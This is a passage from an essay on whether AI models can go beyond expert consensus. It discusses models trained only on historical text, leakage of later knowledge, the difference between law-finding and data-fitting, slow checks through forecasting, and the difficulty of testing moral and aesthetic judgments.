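Their mathematical result is also weaker than they suggest. According to their theorem, the spread of a model's next-token probabilities depends only on the model, the temperature and the preceding text. They infer that the spread cannot reflect whether a question goes beyond the training data. But the question is part of the preceding text, so the spread could still be wider for unfamiliar questions. They cite an experiment in which the spread hardly changed while a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 100 percent on familiar tasks to 17 percent on the hardest ones, but this finding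 is about how certain models behave and does not follow from the theorem.

### Giving up the usual answer

One part of the jump is easier to test. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) asked whether models can abandon their usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out.

In their simplest problem, one arrow leads from a known element into a hidden set, and another leads from the hidden set to a second known element. The task is to fill in the hidden set, and the natural answer is a single element. The researchers then add an operation that rearranges the hidden set. It must move something, undo itself when applied twice, and leave both arrows unchanged. A single element no longer works because it has nowhere to move. With two elements, the one the first arrow points to must stay in place, so the other cannot move either. With three, that element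 can stay in place while the other two swap. The problem allows at most three elements, so this is the only solution apart from the names of the elements.

Three leading models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials on chains of such problems without the extra conditions, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. All 14 models together gave the excluded answer once in 13,300 attempts across all versions of the test.

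A model can therefore easily depart from the usual answer when it knows that answer is wrong. The test doesn't show whether a model can discover the error itself, because the researchers supplied the conditions and the form of the answer. Einstein had to decide which conditions a theory of gravity should meet. Zahavy lists seven that Einstein had settled on by 1913, including the equivalence principle and agreement with Newton for weak gravity.

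In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) consider this choice of questions and principles the most important skill that AI lacks in physics. They divide discoveries into new predictions or devices, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. AI has produced examples of the first two, including predictions of protein structure and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but their table has only a question mark for the third.

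Shalyt and colleagues also note that the best-known AI systems in science have moved away from explicit equations toward programs that predict well without offering a theory. Human physics mostly developed in the opposite direction, from predicting eclipses to finding general laws. They attribute the shift in AI to what people have chosen to build. Few of the prominent systems were built to produce a theoretical framework, so the lack of an AI-made one is weak evidence that AI can't make one.

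*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) extends Zahavy's question to mathematics. It argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of reasoning can by itself explain where new mathematical content comes from. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture may be a small example of such content. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make an Einstein-style breakthrough, Zhang (张, 2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, calls the disproof a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions.

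### The 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed a more direct test of whether AI can go beyond human consensus. He suggested training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity. Checking a new theory is slow, but physicists would recognize this one at once because they already know it.

The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle, the premise that Zahavy considers hardest to find. A model trained on Einstein's papers would mainly have to find the right mathematics, which Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do. Success would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would not refute his argument. Testing whether a model could find that premise on its own would require training text that ends before 1907.

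For this test, a model has to be trained only on text from 1911 or earlier, and there is much less of that than modern text. Researchers can't just tell a current model to ignore everything later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made an early attempt with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. He gave it the elevator thought experiment and descriptions of effects that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to Zhang, the model once described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy. Most of its answers were failures that imitated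 the language of old physics books.

The remark about pulses is weak evidence of discovery. Newton had described light as a stream of particles, so the old text already contained a similar idea. The remark also stands out only to readers who know how physics developed, and in 1900 nobody would have had a good reason to choose it over the model's other suggestions. The prompt for general relativity revealed too much, since it included the scene that Zahavy says Einstein had to imagine.

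*GPT-1905*, which Hla wrote under the name mhla, describes another model, with 3.29 billion parameters. It was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers published before 1905. That text covers Planck's early work but not special relativity or the photon, so the model is a suitable starting point for trying to rediscover Einstein's work of 1905. Hla reports no such rediscovery.

### A model from 1930

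A larger model called talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) want to find out whether such models can anticipate later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 account of a general computing machine. They have not yet reported such a success.

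Researchers have tested whether models trained on text from before the computer age can learn to program. They gave each model several examples of functions in Python, a modern programming language, and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than matching models trained on web pages, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, one of these models, talkie, was given a function that shifts every letter five places forward in the alphabet. It changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the function that shifts the letters back.

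No text from 1930 contains Python, so talkie must have learned the pattern from its prompt. This is good evidence that a model can use notation it has only just seen, but the step beyond the examples was very small. Code can also be checked by running it, so the test doesn't show how a model would choose among explanations that nobody can check.

Levine and colleagues also gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable each description was to the model. Descriptions of events after 1930, particularly those from the 1950s and 1960s, were less probable than descriptions of earlier events. But a description of a computer or a satellite may be improbable because the words are unfamiliar, even if the model could have predicted some of the developments behind it, so these results may not show how well talkie can predict the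 future.

### Leaked knowledge and small models

Keeping later knowledge out of the training text has proved difficult. An old book may carry a modern introduction, and a library may record the wrong date for a document. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the current version can still give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also exposed talkie to modern influence in later training by using Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. Hla's first model had a similar problem. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a cleaner version, the standard version's training data included some text from after 1900.

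Tests for leaks of later knowledge are still imprecise. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that models trained on old text begin to assign lower probabilities to events shortly before and after their cutoffs. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) took the same kind of measurement on a model of classical Chinese and found a gradual change. It began before the model's 1840 cutoff because the court chronicles that make up most of its text on the period end in 1820. Some models without that cutoff showed a similar change, including one whose training data contained the test text. The measurement therefore can't prove that a model's training text is free of later knowledge.

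The models are also small. GPT-1905 was trained on about 1/325 as much text as the largest models of early 2024 are thought to have used, and talkie on about 1/50. Much of talkie's text is of poor quality because computers transcribed it from scanned pages. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, training on such transcriptions was only 30 percent as effective as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the computer transcriptions raised this to 70 percent.

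These results are hard to interpret because a model that succeeds might have read the answer in leaked text, and one that fails might have succeeded if it were larger. Hla's failures are therefore weak evidence about what current systems could have done with the same knowledge. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned a model comparable to GPT-3 (2020) for that summer. They also estimated that over a trillion tokens of old text might be available, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind. Even the planned models would be much weaker than the systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026.

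### Finding a law instead of fitting the data

Invented problems avoid leaks because the researchers decide what the answer is. In an experiment that Zhang describes, Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but did not find the law. Its results implied a different incorrect law for each system. Zahavy cites a 2025 paper by the same group as evidence that a model can fit its data without capturing the structure behind them.

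The experiment shows why theories shouldn't be judged only by how well they predict familiar data. It also suggests another check that doesn't depend on opinion. A law of gravity should be the same for every planetary system, so a program could reject any proposed law that changes from one to the next. Mullainathan wants developers to judge AI systems partly by how simple their theories are and how much they explain. Someone has to decide how much weight to give simplicity, but a program can then apply that standard without using information about which theory experts prefer.

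Other researchers have built simulated worlds with unusual force laws, where a model can run experiments and revise its first guess. This tests more of the process of discovery than a fixed dataset does. But each experiment gives an immediate answer, and the researchers already know the law.

Real research problems are harder to grade. In a test called AInstein, models were graded as solving over 70 percent of research problems but matched the published solution in under 19 percent. The models may have found good alternatives, or the grading may have accepted plausible ideas that would fail in practice. Finding out requires trying the ideas, which takes longer than reading them.

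### Checks that take years

A slow test can still show that expert opinion is wrong, but it limits how many ideas anyone can try. Suppose there are 1,000 possible explanations for how a disease spreads, and a laboratory can test ten a year. Testing all of them would take a century. If existing medical records rule out 980, testing the other 20 takes two years. If the laboratory instead starts with the explanations that experts find most plausible, their opinion may delay the discovery of a correct but unpopular one for most of the century, even though it has no effect on the test results.

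AI may also speed up the tests. Zhang reports that some groups are developing systems in which an AI plans experiments, robots carry them out and the AI uses the results to form new hypotheses. This helps most when equipment and labor cause the delay, but it can't shorten a study that has to follow a disease for ten years.

Forecasts offer another slow check, because events eventually show whether they were right. The time this takes depends on how strongly a model disagrees with the experts. Suppose experts give each of a series of unrelated events a 10 percent chance, while a model gives each a 30 percent chance, and the model is right. On average, each outcome multiplies the odds in the model's favor by e^D, where

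D = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.154

After about 20 events, the outcomes would typically be 20 times as likely under the model's figure as under the experts'. If the model's figure were 12 percent instead of 30, reaching that ratio would take about 1,400 events. So people can confirm a large departure from consensus fairly soon if enough similar events occur, but confirming a small one may take decades.

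A model's good record on past forecasts is also a reason to trust its next forecast before the outcome is known, but a weaker reason when the new question differs from the old ones. For example, a good record on hundreds of elections is little evidence that a model can forecast the effects of a new technology.

Models trained on old text could make this kind of testing much faster. A model that knows nothing after 1930 can make forecasts for 1940, and researchers can score them immediately. They could also use the scores as rewards in further training, which would teach the model to rely on evidence that turned out to matter instead of on what people believed in 1930. Leaked knowledge of later events would be a serious problem here, because the training would reward the model for recalling those events instead of predicting them. The method also works only for questions that history has answered,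 so it can't test a forecast of how a war would have gone if one side had made a different decision.

### Ethics and taste

Some questions may never become checkable. No experiment alone can settle whether it is wrong to eat animals or whether one novel is better than another. Philosophers disagree about what would make an answer to such questions correct, and whether an AI could go beyond human consensus on them depends on which philosophers are right.

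Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If so, a model could be right about a moral question when everyone else is wrong. But there is no agreed method for showing that the model is right, comparable to radiocarbon dating, which can show that most people are wrong about the age of a skeleton.

Another view is that the right answer is the one people would reach if they were fully informed, consistent and impartial. A model could then go beyond present opinion by working out what people would conclude under those conditions. It might show that a common belief depends on a factual mistake, for example about whether fish feel pain, or that it conflicts with a principle its holders accept. Others can check both kinds of argument, but they have no similar way to check how much weight to give freedom when it conflicts with equality. A model that learned from human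 ratings would tend to favor the balance its raters preferred.

If moral correctness is only whatever a society currently approves of, then by definition neither a person nor an AI can go beyond that society's moral consensus. This view also implies that the first opponents of slavery were wrong as long as most people around them accepted it, which many philosophers consider a strong reason to reject the view.

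Waiting to see whether people come to agree with a moral argument is not a reliable way to check it. People can change their minds for bad reasons, and a widely used AI could itself cause the change. If a model argues for an unpopular view and most people hold it ten years later, the model may have been right or merely persuasive.

Later agreement is a more natural test in matters of taste. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1757 that the standard of taste is the shared verdict of experienced and unprejudiced critics, and that great works continue to please people in different times and places. On this view, a model could recognize a great work before most critics do. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold poorly when it appeared in 1851, and critics came to regard it as a masterpiece only in the 20th century. A model trained on text from before 1900 that ranked it among the greatest American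 novels would have contradicted most critics of the time and agreed with later ones. Human readers would still have made the final judgment. Philosophers disagree about whether the model's ranking could have been correct if readers had never come to admire the book.
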